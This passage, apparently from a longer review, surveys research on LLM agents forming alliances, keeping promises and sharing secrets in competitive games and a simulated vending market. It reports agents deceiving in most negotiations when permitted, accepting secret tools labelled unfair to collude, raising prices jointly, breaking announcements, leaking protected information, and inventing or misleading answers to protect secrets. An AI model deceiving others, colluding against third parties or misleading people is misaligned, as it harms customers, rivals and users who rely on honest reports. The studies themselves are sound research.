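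| Added instruction | Games won | Accepted without a counteroffer | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 68.5% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| Propose deals in your own favour | 30.9% | 51.5% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask others for support armies | 30.9% | 55.2% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 66.9% | 77.0% | 7.4% |

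Permission to deceive raised the win rate the most, from 22.2% to 32.7%, or about 17 extra wins in 162 games. The other two successful prompts raised it almost as much and contained no instruction to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show that lying works better than hard bargaining.

All three gains came at the expense of opponents who were easy to deal with. The agent that deceived in 83% of its negotiations still closed a deal in 93.8% of them, almost the same as the 93.9% without the prompt. Its opponents could reread their earlier conversations with it, but they kept agreeing to its offers. In the Arena, an agent that bargained this trustingly would be as useful to a rival as to a real teammate.

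The gains would probably shrink if every agent had the same prompt, because each game still has only one winner. The original prompt also pushed agents towards shifting alliances by naming the negotiation tool "collude" and describing deals as flexible and non-binding.

Keeping to one partner made agents more honest and reliable. They also won less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Agents that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3% of their games, a clear decline. So in this game, an agent needs alliances but may do worse if it is too loyal to one.

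### Private channels that others don't have

Every player in the conquest game can negotiate in private. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave that advantage to only one pair. They offered an agent a secret tool and told it the tool was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted. One tool was a private message channel, and the other was a secret hint about strategy.

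The experiments used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. A player can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz later tested four newer models in Liar's Bar. The table shows how often some of the models accepted when the offer described the tool as unfair and when it described the tool neutrally.

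| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

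Most of the newer models refused more often than GPT-4.1 when they read that a tool was unfair. But all of them accepted the channel every time the offer didn't mention the unfairness, and a rival looking for an accomplice wouldn't mention it either.

Raising ethical concerns in the offer lowered acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the larger models in the main experiment, but three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half the time. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points also lowered acceptance in some models. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still accepted the channel every time.

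Zeng and Rudzicz count every acceptance as a failure, which seems too strict for the neutral offers. The neutral wording says that access is private and exclusive, but an agent could reasonably take a private chat for an ordinary part of the game. It is stronger evidence that models accepted tools labelled unfair, though most models accepted nearly any tool, including fair ones available to everybody.

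An alliance also requires the invited agent to agree. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. An agent that always refuses can therefore prevent a lot of collusion, as long as the others keep inviting it.

Pairs that did form took advantage of the other players. Four small open models played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, members of a pair with a private channel challenged 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 80% of their messages revealed the sender's cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the players outside the pair almost stopped freezing others and cleaning, and their scores levelled off.

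Nothing enforced the promises not to challenge, but everyone would have seen a player break one immediately. In the conquest game, by contrast, a partner can move armies where its ally can't see them.

### The early test with GPT-4

Agents can start cooperating with competitors without a special tool or an invitation. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this early on in *Shall We Team Up*, mainly with GPT-4, and avoided any wording that suggested cooperation. Two agents set prices for competing firms over hundreds of rounds. The competitive price was 6, and the price that would maximize the firms' combined profit was 8. Without communication, prices settled around 7. When the agents could talk, they started discussing prices within the first 30 rounds and eventually raised them to nearly 8.

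The study's other two scenarios are weaker evidence. In one, 24 agents each picked a number, and everyone closest to two thirds of the average won a dollar. Agreeing on the same number made them all winners, so cooperation required no sacrifice. In the other, 100 agents had to leave a room. When the agents could talk, all of them had escaped after 50 rounds, and when they couldn't, an average of 99.8 had.

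Newer agents suggest deals sooner and are more calculating about when to cooperate. The GPT-4 firms approached a joint price gradually, while agents in the Arena proposed exact price floors and sometimes undercut them immediately. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most one-off dilemmas, while five more recent model set-ups almost always defected. The recent ones cooperated when repeated play or a contract made it profitable. An alliance with a newer model may therefore depend more on whether the model still gains from it.

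### What a promise is worth without enforcement

Game theorists call a promise that costs nothing and binds nobody cheap talk. An agent that cares only about its own result will keep such a promise as long as keeping it pays. Let *g* be what the agent gains now by breaking the promise, *v* the value of its partner's cooperation in each later round, and *δ* the chance that another round follows. If a broken promise ends the cooperation for good, keeping it pays when

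*g* < *vδ* / (1 − *δ*)

For the two agents that exchange supplier tips, breaking a promise to send a tip saves $300, and each later exchange is worth $900. If there is an 80% chance of another round each time, an agent that breaks its promise loses $3,600 in future exchanges on average, so it should keep its promise. At 25%, the average loss is $300, the same as the saving. In a round that is certainly the last, the agent loses no future exchanges by breaking its promise.

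In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six kinds of single-round game. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly promised to do, and the model then chose its move in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly when doing so earned them more. This figure probably overstates their dishonesty, because the researchers had made the promises on the models' behalf, and a model might take a promise more seriously if it made the promise itself.

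In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents did choose their own announcements. Groups of five played the six games for ten rounds, and each agent wrote a private plan before its announcement. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in a game where diners split a restaurant bill equally, so the others helped pay for anything expensive that one diner ordered. It broke only 15% in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, which gives players a reason to coordinate. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game, but 62% in one where somebody had to volunteer to give up some of their own reward for the group. Where agents broke their word most often, they had usually planned to from the start.

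Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt anyone. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of its announcements in the restaurant game because it kept announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one, which saved the others money. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting gap in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

Promises of active help may be especially likely to be broken. In the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances that nobody enforces, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that the promises models broke most often were to support a partner or join an attack. Keeping either promise requires a player to use forces it could otherwise have used for itself.

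### When agents know which round is last

Even a long alliance becomes less reliable when both partners know when it will end. In the last round of Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro always defected, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more often than the 10–20% of the time typical of people in that round. An agent can also start to defect before the end. In a game where two sellers choose how much to produce, Yao and colleagues saw an agent produce 4.5 units in the ninth round, more than the 3.75 that would have been best for both sellers. In the last round it produced 5.25, exactly the amount that maximised its own profit.

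Hiding when a game will end can help sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and they cooperated 89–95% of the time right up to the end. This result isn't directly comparable with Affonso's because the models and conditions were different. Teo compared known and uncertain endings with the same model, the largest instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 in the study, and it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens to a common pool when the end was uncertain. Smaller versions showed no such difference.

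The conquest game has no fixed last turn, but cooperation weakens when a partner needs only one more territory, much as it would in a final round. The Arena has both problems. Its agents compete for a simulated year, so a rival that has traded honest supplier tips for eleven months has less reason to send another in the final week. Checking that a partner is a teammate doesn't solve this under individual scoring, because a real teammate would have the same incentive.

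### Contracts that hold agents to a deal

Another solution is to make promises binding. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of agents cross a board of red and blue squares. One agent had chips for the red squares and the other for the blue, so they often had to spend chips on each other's moves. When their promises to do so were not binding, they failed to keep them 32% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some of these failures may have been innocent, since an agent could run out of chips.

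When the agents could agree on a contract that a program carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with the automatic one, but only 46% with a contract in ordinary language, which another model had to interpret at every move. The agents seem to have relied too much on the ordinary-language contract, because they made fewer of the additional deals they still needed.

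Contracts also worked best when Tewolde and colleagues compared ways of encouraging self-interested agents to cooperate. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), agents averaged 7% without any help and 80% with contracts that let them pay each other for cooperating. Scores were 59% when agents played repeatedly with the same partner, with no fixed end, and 23–32% when partners changed every round and agents could only look up each other's records. Reputation alone may therefore give little protection to agents that keep switching allies.

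In these experiments, everyone affected by a contract could take part in negotiating it, but in a market, two sellers can make a deal without giving their customers or other competitors a say. An enforceable contract would have stopped Arena agents from undercutting their own price floors, so customers would have paid more.

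## How much to tell a partner

Even with a reliable partner, an agent has to decide whether to share everything it knows or only what their joint work requires. In February, the Claude agents lost control of information about their supplier prices by sharing it with the wrong agents. But a well-chosen partner can also pass information on, and a temporary ally can keep using it after the alliance ends.

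### Sharing within part of a supply chain

*LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested partial sharing with the Beer Game, a standard exercise in supply chain research. Four agents run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer. Each firm orders from the next one up the chain, and goods take time to arrive, so an agent has to order before it knows what it will need. Each agent pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders, and aims to keep its own costs low.

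Small changes in customer demand tend to grow as they move up such a chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. For example, a retailer that sells four extra crates might order eight more in case demand keeps rising. The wholesaler sees only the retailer's order and might order twelve more. If it knew the retailer had sold only four more, it could order less.

Jiang and colleagues compared five conditions, in which no firms shared information, all four did, or only one neighbouring pair did (retailer and wholesaler, wholesaler and distributor, or distributor and manufacturer). The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B or Llama 3.1-8B, and each set-up had 32 runs of 20 periods. Orders varied significantly less with any kind of sharing than with none. The researchers conclude that partial sharing can benefit the whole chain about as much as full transparency.

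This would help a cautious agent, because two firms could steady the chain while the other two shared nothing. But Jiang and colleagues don't report how much each kind of sharing reduced the swings. Both kinds could be significantly better than no sharing even if one helped twice as much as the other.

The choice of model also mattered. DeepSeek's orders were steadier than the other models' in every condition. Replacing two agents in a Llama chain with stronger models made the orders about as steady as in an all-Qwen chain. Sharing may not help every kind of agent. In similar simulations, *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) found that sharing reduced the bullwhip effect among risk-averse and risk-neutral agents, but could reduce it less, or even worsen it, among risk-seeking agents.

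The Beer Game leaves out the dangers that matter most in the Arena. Its four firms are each other's customers and suppliers and don't compete for the same buyers, so no agent could pass a partner's figures to a rival. The study suggests that a team can work well without telling everyone everything, but it doesn't show that partial sharing keeps information safe.

### When a partner passes information on

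Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied what happens to protected information after an agent has properly shared it. In their 485 scenarios, an agent with permission to receive the information might forward it to an agent without permission, simply because they are working together. None of the agents is malicious.

The rate at which protected information reached newly added agents rose from 0% to 52.2% as the groups changed. Only the 52.2% is useful, because the 0% comes from groups of two, which had no added agents to tell. Leak rates also differed by a factor of 150 between the software frameworks that connected the agents, with the group's structure held fixed.

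Ogundoyin and Ikram then tested a filter that looks for protected information in a message and disguises it only if the recipient isn't authorised to have it. Without any filter, unauthorised recipients got the information in 96.7% of cases. The filter reduced this to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of permitted sharing. Removing all protected information from every message reduced leaks slightly further, to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of permitted sharing.

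So checking the recipient is much better than treating every message alike. Almost all the remaining leaks happened because the filter failed to recognise the protected information. The filter also needs a list of who may know what, which would have been hard to write for the February matches, where the agents didn't know who was on their team.

An owner who reads only an agent's finished work will miss many of these leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found leaks in 68.8% of messages between agents but only 27.2% of final outputs.

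### Keeping secrets in a negotiation

A filter is less useful when the secret bears directly on the task. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations of this kind for groups of three to seven agents. In one, officials and companies plan a new supply of renewable energy. A city's representative needs a quick deal because a new data centre will raise demand by 15%, but a confidentiality agreement forbids mentioning the centre. In a sample run, the city's agent told another agent that a "new mega project" was coming.

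Agents could send messages to one member of the group or to everyone, and had ten rounds to agree on a proposal. In some runs, their instructions listed the secret facts and the penalty for revealing them. In others, they had to work out for themselves what to keep private. The table shows the share of private facts they leaked, including hints from which someone could infer part of a secret.

| Model | Secrets not identified | Secrets identified | Leaked in full when identified |
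|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Telling the agents what was secret reduced leaks less than one might expect. Most of the remaining leaks were hints, which are harder to avoid because an agent has to explain what it wants without revealing why.

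Juneja and colleagues found that agents tended to meet more of a task's requirements when they leaked more, and describe this as a trade-off between privacy and success. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally scored highest. Llama 4 Maverick leaked much less than GPT-4 but scored lowest of all, perhaps because it barely took part in the negotiations, so a low leak rate isn't necessarily a sign of skill.

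The agents rarely reached agreement, whether or not anyone had identified the secrets. GPT-4 agents all accepted the same proposal in 13.5% of negotiations when nobody had and 9.2% when somebody had. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 7.9% and 6.6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether secrecy costs task success

In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by having agents work with and without secrets to protect. In 100 scenarios, two agents with different owners produced something together, such as a schedule. The agent that started the task could be paired with any of four models, and the table groups the results by the starting agent's model.

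| Model that started | Tasks completed without secrecy rules | Tasks completed with them | Completed with no secret revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |

With secrecy rules, the two stronger models' task completion rates fell by about ten percentage points, while the two weaker models completed slightly more tasks. All four met a smaller share of each task's requirements on average. Park and colleagues' claim that secrecy harms collaboration is therefore well supported for partial progress, but for finished tasks it is supported only for the two stronger models.

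Some of the damage came from how the agents kept secrets. In about 35% of the sampled cases, agents answered so vaguely that their partners had to keep asking for details. Invented details accounted for 41% of the sampled task failures. An invented answer is worse than a refusal, because the partner may rely on it without knowing that anything is missing.

Secrecy can also make agents less honest. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had agents assign four employees to two tasks at a simulated company. Alice and Carol had privately told colleagues that they refused to work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. Another agent kept asking what the real obstacle was. An agent could reveal the secret, give a misleading reason, decline to explain, or accept the assignment its user wanted to avoid.

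Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents on seven recent open-weight models revealed that Alice or Carol was avoiding Bob. A general instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%, but the share of agents that misled nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to reveal the secret, while Claude Opus 5 rarely revealed it but often misled the others. Also telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce the number of false claims.

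With the general instruction, only 16 of 70 runs ended with a valid assignment. Alice's and Carol's agents usually wanted the same task, and one of them had to give way. Openness would not have removed that conflict, so secrecy does not explain all of the deadlocks.

What an agent discloses also matters more than how much. In *CalBench* (2026), Zou, Yao and colleagues had five agents book meetings without seeing each other's calendars. The goal was to keep the total disruption from moved appointments as low as possible. For comparison, they ran simple programs with fixed rules. One told the organiser how much disruption each time slot would cause, and booked every meeting. The most private program revealed nothing by the study's measure, but booked less than half of the meetings. A third revealed about twice as much as the first and did no better.

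Among the language models, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little when some appointments were harder to move than others, yet it had the highest unnecessary costs and divided them least fairly. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less but had the lowest unnecessary costs and divided them most fairly. This may be because GPT-5.4 Mini rarely mentioned its own costs or constraints, doing so in 6.3% of the messages checked, compared with 29.2% for the other models. It may just have been following its instructions, which told agents not to share their cost figures and to describe difficulties only in general terms. Rules like these can easily keep agents from sharing information their teammates need.

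### How information leaks through a supplier

A competitor can sometimes learn a secret without being told. *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (Li, 2002) analysed retailers that compete with each other and buy from the same manufacturer. A retailer may know something about demand or its own costs, and can choose whether to tell the manufacturer.

Sharing has two effects in this model. The direct effect comes from changes in what the retailer and the manufacturer do. For example, the manufacturer may raise its price after hearing that demand is strong. The leakage effect comes from the other retailers, which can infer the information from the informed firms' actions. An Arena agent might tell a wholesaler that a heatwave has doubled its water sales, to explain a large order. If the wholesaler then raises its prices for everybody, a rival can guess that demand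 is strong.

Li found that the direct effect always discourages sharing. The leakage effect discourages retailers from sharing what they know about demand, but encourages them to share their costs. In a small example that shows why, two sellers each choose how much to sell, and the price in dollars is a demand figure minus the total quantity. Normally the demand figure is 10 and each seller's cost is $2 per unit. In one case, one seller privately learns whether the demand figure is 8 or 12. In the other, it learns whether its own cost is $1 or $3. The two values are equally likely in each case. The table shows that seller's average profit, leaving out any change in the supplier's price.

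| What the seller learns | Rival can't infer it | Rival infers it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | $8.11 | $7.56 |
| Its own cost | $7.36 | $7.56 |

A rival that infers strong demand sells more, which lowers the price just when the informed seller could have earned the most. But a rival that infers that the seller has low costs expects the seller to sell a lot, so it sells less. The seller gains more from this than it loses when its costs turn out to be high.

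The result about costs probably doesn't apply to the Arena, where customers buy from the cheapest machine. A rival that learned of an agent's low costs would have no reason to compete less aggressively, and it would have a good reason to look for the same supplier.

Orders can reveal information even if the buyer explains nothing. *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* models two competing firms that share a supplier. Only one firm is informed about demand, but information about its orders reaches the other. The informed firm could hide strong demand by ordering less than it wants, but it might then run out of stock. It could also split its order between suppliers, but lose a bulk discount. An agent that tells its partner nothing may therefore still have to accept a worse outcome to keep a secret.

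### Learning races

A partner can also become a problem by learning too quickly. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, distinguish two kinds of benefit from an alliance between firms that want to learn from each other. Private benefits, such as a skill a firm can use in its own business, go to one partner, while common benefits go to all the partners together. A firm competes hardest with its partner when its private benefits are large compared with the common ones.

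Suppose two vending operators, A and B, each know four suppliers that the other doesn't. Each supplier contact saves its recipient $1,200 and costs the giver $300 in lost sales, as in the earlier example. The operators agree to trade one contact a month and combine their orders to get a bulk discount. An operator can keep using the contacts after the alliance ends, so they are a private benefit. The discount is a common benefit because it disappears when either partner leaves.

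B forwards its invoices to prove its prices, and each month the invoices happen to name a second supplier, so A learns two contacts a month while B learns one. After two months, A knows all four of B's suppliers and has given away only two of its own. The table shows what each operator gains from the contacts alone.

| | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|
| They trade for all four months | $3,600 | $3,600 |
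| A leaves after two months | $4,200 | $1,200 |

A has nothing more to learn and would lose $300 on each of the two contacts it still owes, so it gains $600 by leaving. It should stay and hand over the contacts if the discount would save it another $1,200, but leave if the discount would save only $480. Leaving costs B $2,400, so the two operators together are $1,800 poorer.

B can work this out in advance. It might stop sending invoices, delay its own contacts or try to learn A's suppliers faster. A could then do the same, and both would put more effort into learning than into helping. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) describe both these learning races and free-riding as pursuing private benefit at the expense of total value. *The interorganizational learning dilemma* (1998) describes the problem from B's side, where being a good partner invites exploitation.

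Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objects that the framework by Khanna and colleagues relies on simple economic models and is somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. The vending example has the same weakness because it assumes each operator has a fixed stock of contacts. In the Arena, suppliers go out of business, so A might soon need B's help again. If the operators regularly found new contacts, both would have a reason to stay in the partnership.

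A firm may need months to learn a partner's skill, but an AI agent can use a supplier's address as soon as it reads the email. If B sends all four contacts in one message, the race ends immediately. A has gained $4,800 and would lose $1,200 by sending its own list in return.

### Rules for limited sharing

Sharing in small reciprocal steps limits the damage from trusting a stranger. It would also limit B's losses in a learning race, as long as neither operator knows which trade will be the last. None of the experiments here compared small steps with one large exchange.

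Some evidence suggests that agents would find it hard to keep the steps small. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran 4,410 pairings of users and tasks in which two agents talked on their users' behalf. Agents on small and medium-sized open models leaked up to three times as much private information over six turns as in one. They didn't necessarily leak more per turn, but an exchange in many steps gives an agent more chances to say too much.

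Reciprocity can lead an agent to disclose too much. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network of 2,533 agents and found that the agents were several times more likely to disclose something sensitive after another agent had done so. The paper gives two figures for the increase, eight times and 5.1 times. Some of the increase may come from the topic, since people's health is likely to come up repeatedly in a thread about health. Still, a rival might be able to get an agent to disclose sensitive information by first sharing a minor secret of its own.

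An agent should decide what it is willing to share before it writes the first message. Park and colleagues found that about 75% of the worst privacy failures came in an agent's first three interactions, when a stranger has had the least time to show it can be trusted.

Another rule is to share results but not sources. In the earlier market with 40 sales a day, an agent with a 50-cent supplier charged $0.99 and earned $19.60 a day. Suppose it tells another agent what it pays but not who the supplier is, and the other agent uses this to bargain its own supplier down to $0.75. If the other agent is a rival, the first must charge $0.74 to undercut it, and earns $9.60. If it had named the supplier, competition could have reduced its profit to almost nothing. The drawback is that a true teammate also saves less without the name, and can't check the price it was given.

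*CalBench* comes closest to testing this rule. Its agents had to say when they were free without saying what their other appointments were, and Zou and colleagues found no leaks of those details. Agents do worse when others can infer private information from what they share. In *Trilemma*, agents often checked that a message didn't name Bob, then posted that the "pairing" on his task was the problem. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) found a similar problem in the Chameleon Game, in which all players but one know a secret word and give hints to show that they know it. The agents identified the outsider but gave hints that revealed the word. An agent trying to prove to a stranger that it is a teammate could make the same mistake.

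Agents can also share only information that loses value quickly. A tip about a wholesaler's three-day sale is useful to a teammate today and nearly worthless to a rival next week, whereas a supplier's name may be valuable all year. Short-lived tips also give a partner a reason to stay, because it will need new ones. But they are safe only if they don't reveal anything of lasting value, and the tip about the sale also reveals who the wholesaler is. None of these studies tested this rule on agents.

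The methods that researchers have tested more thoroughly don't rely on the agent's discretion. Besides filters on outgoing messages, *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a design that gives an agent only the data its task requires, so it can't leak a supplier's name it never received. This would be difficult in the Arena, where the same agent buys the stock and writes to the others, but a company could have one agent deal with suppliers and another talk to partners, knowing only what the company was prepared to share.
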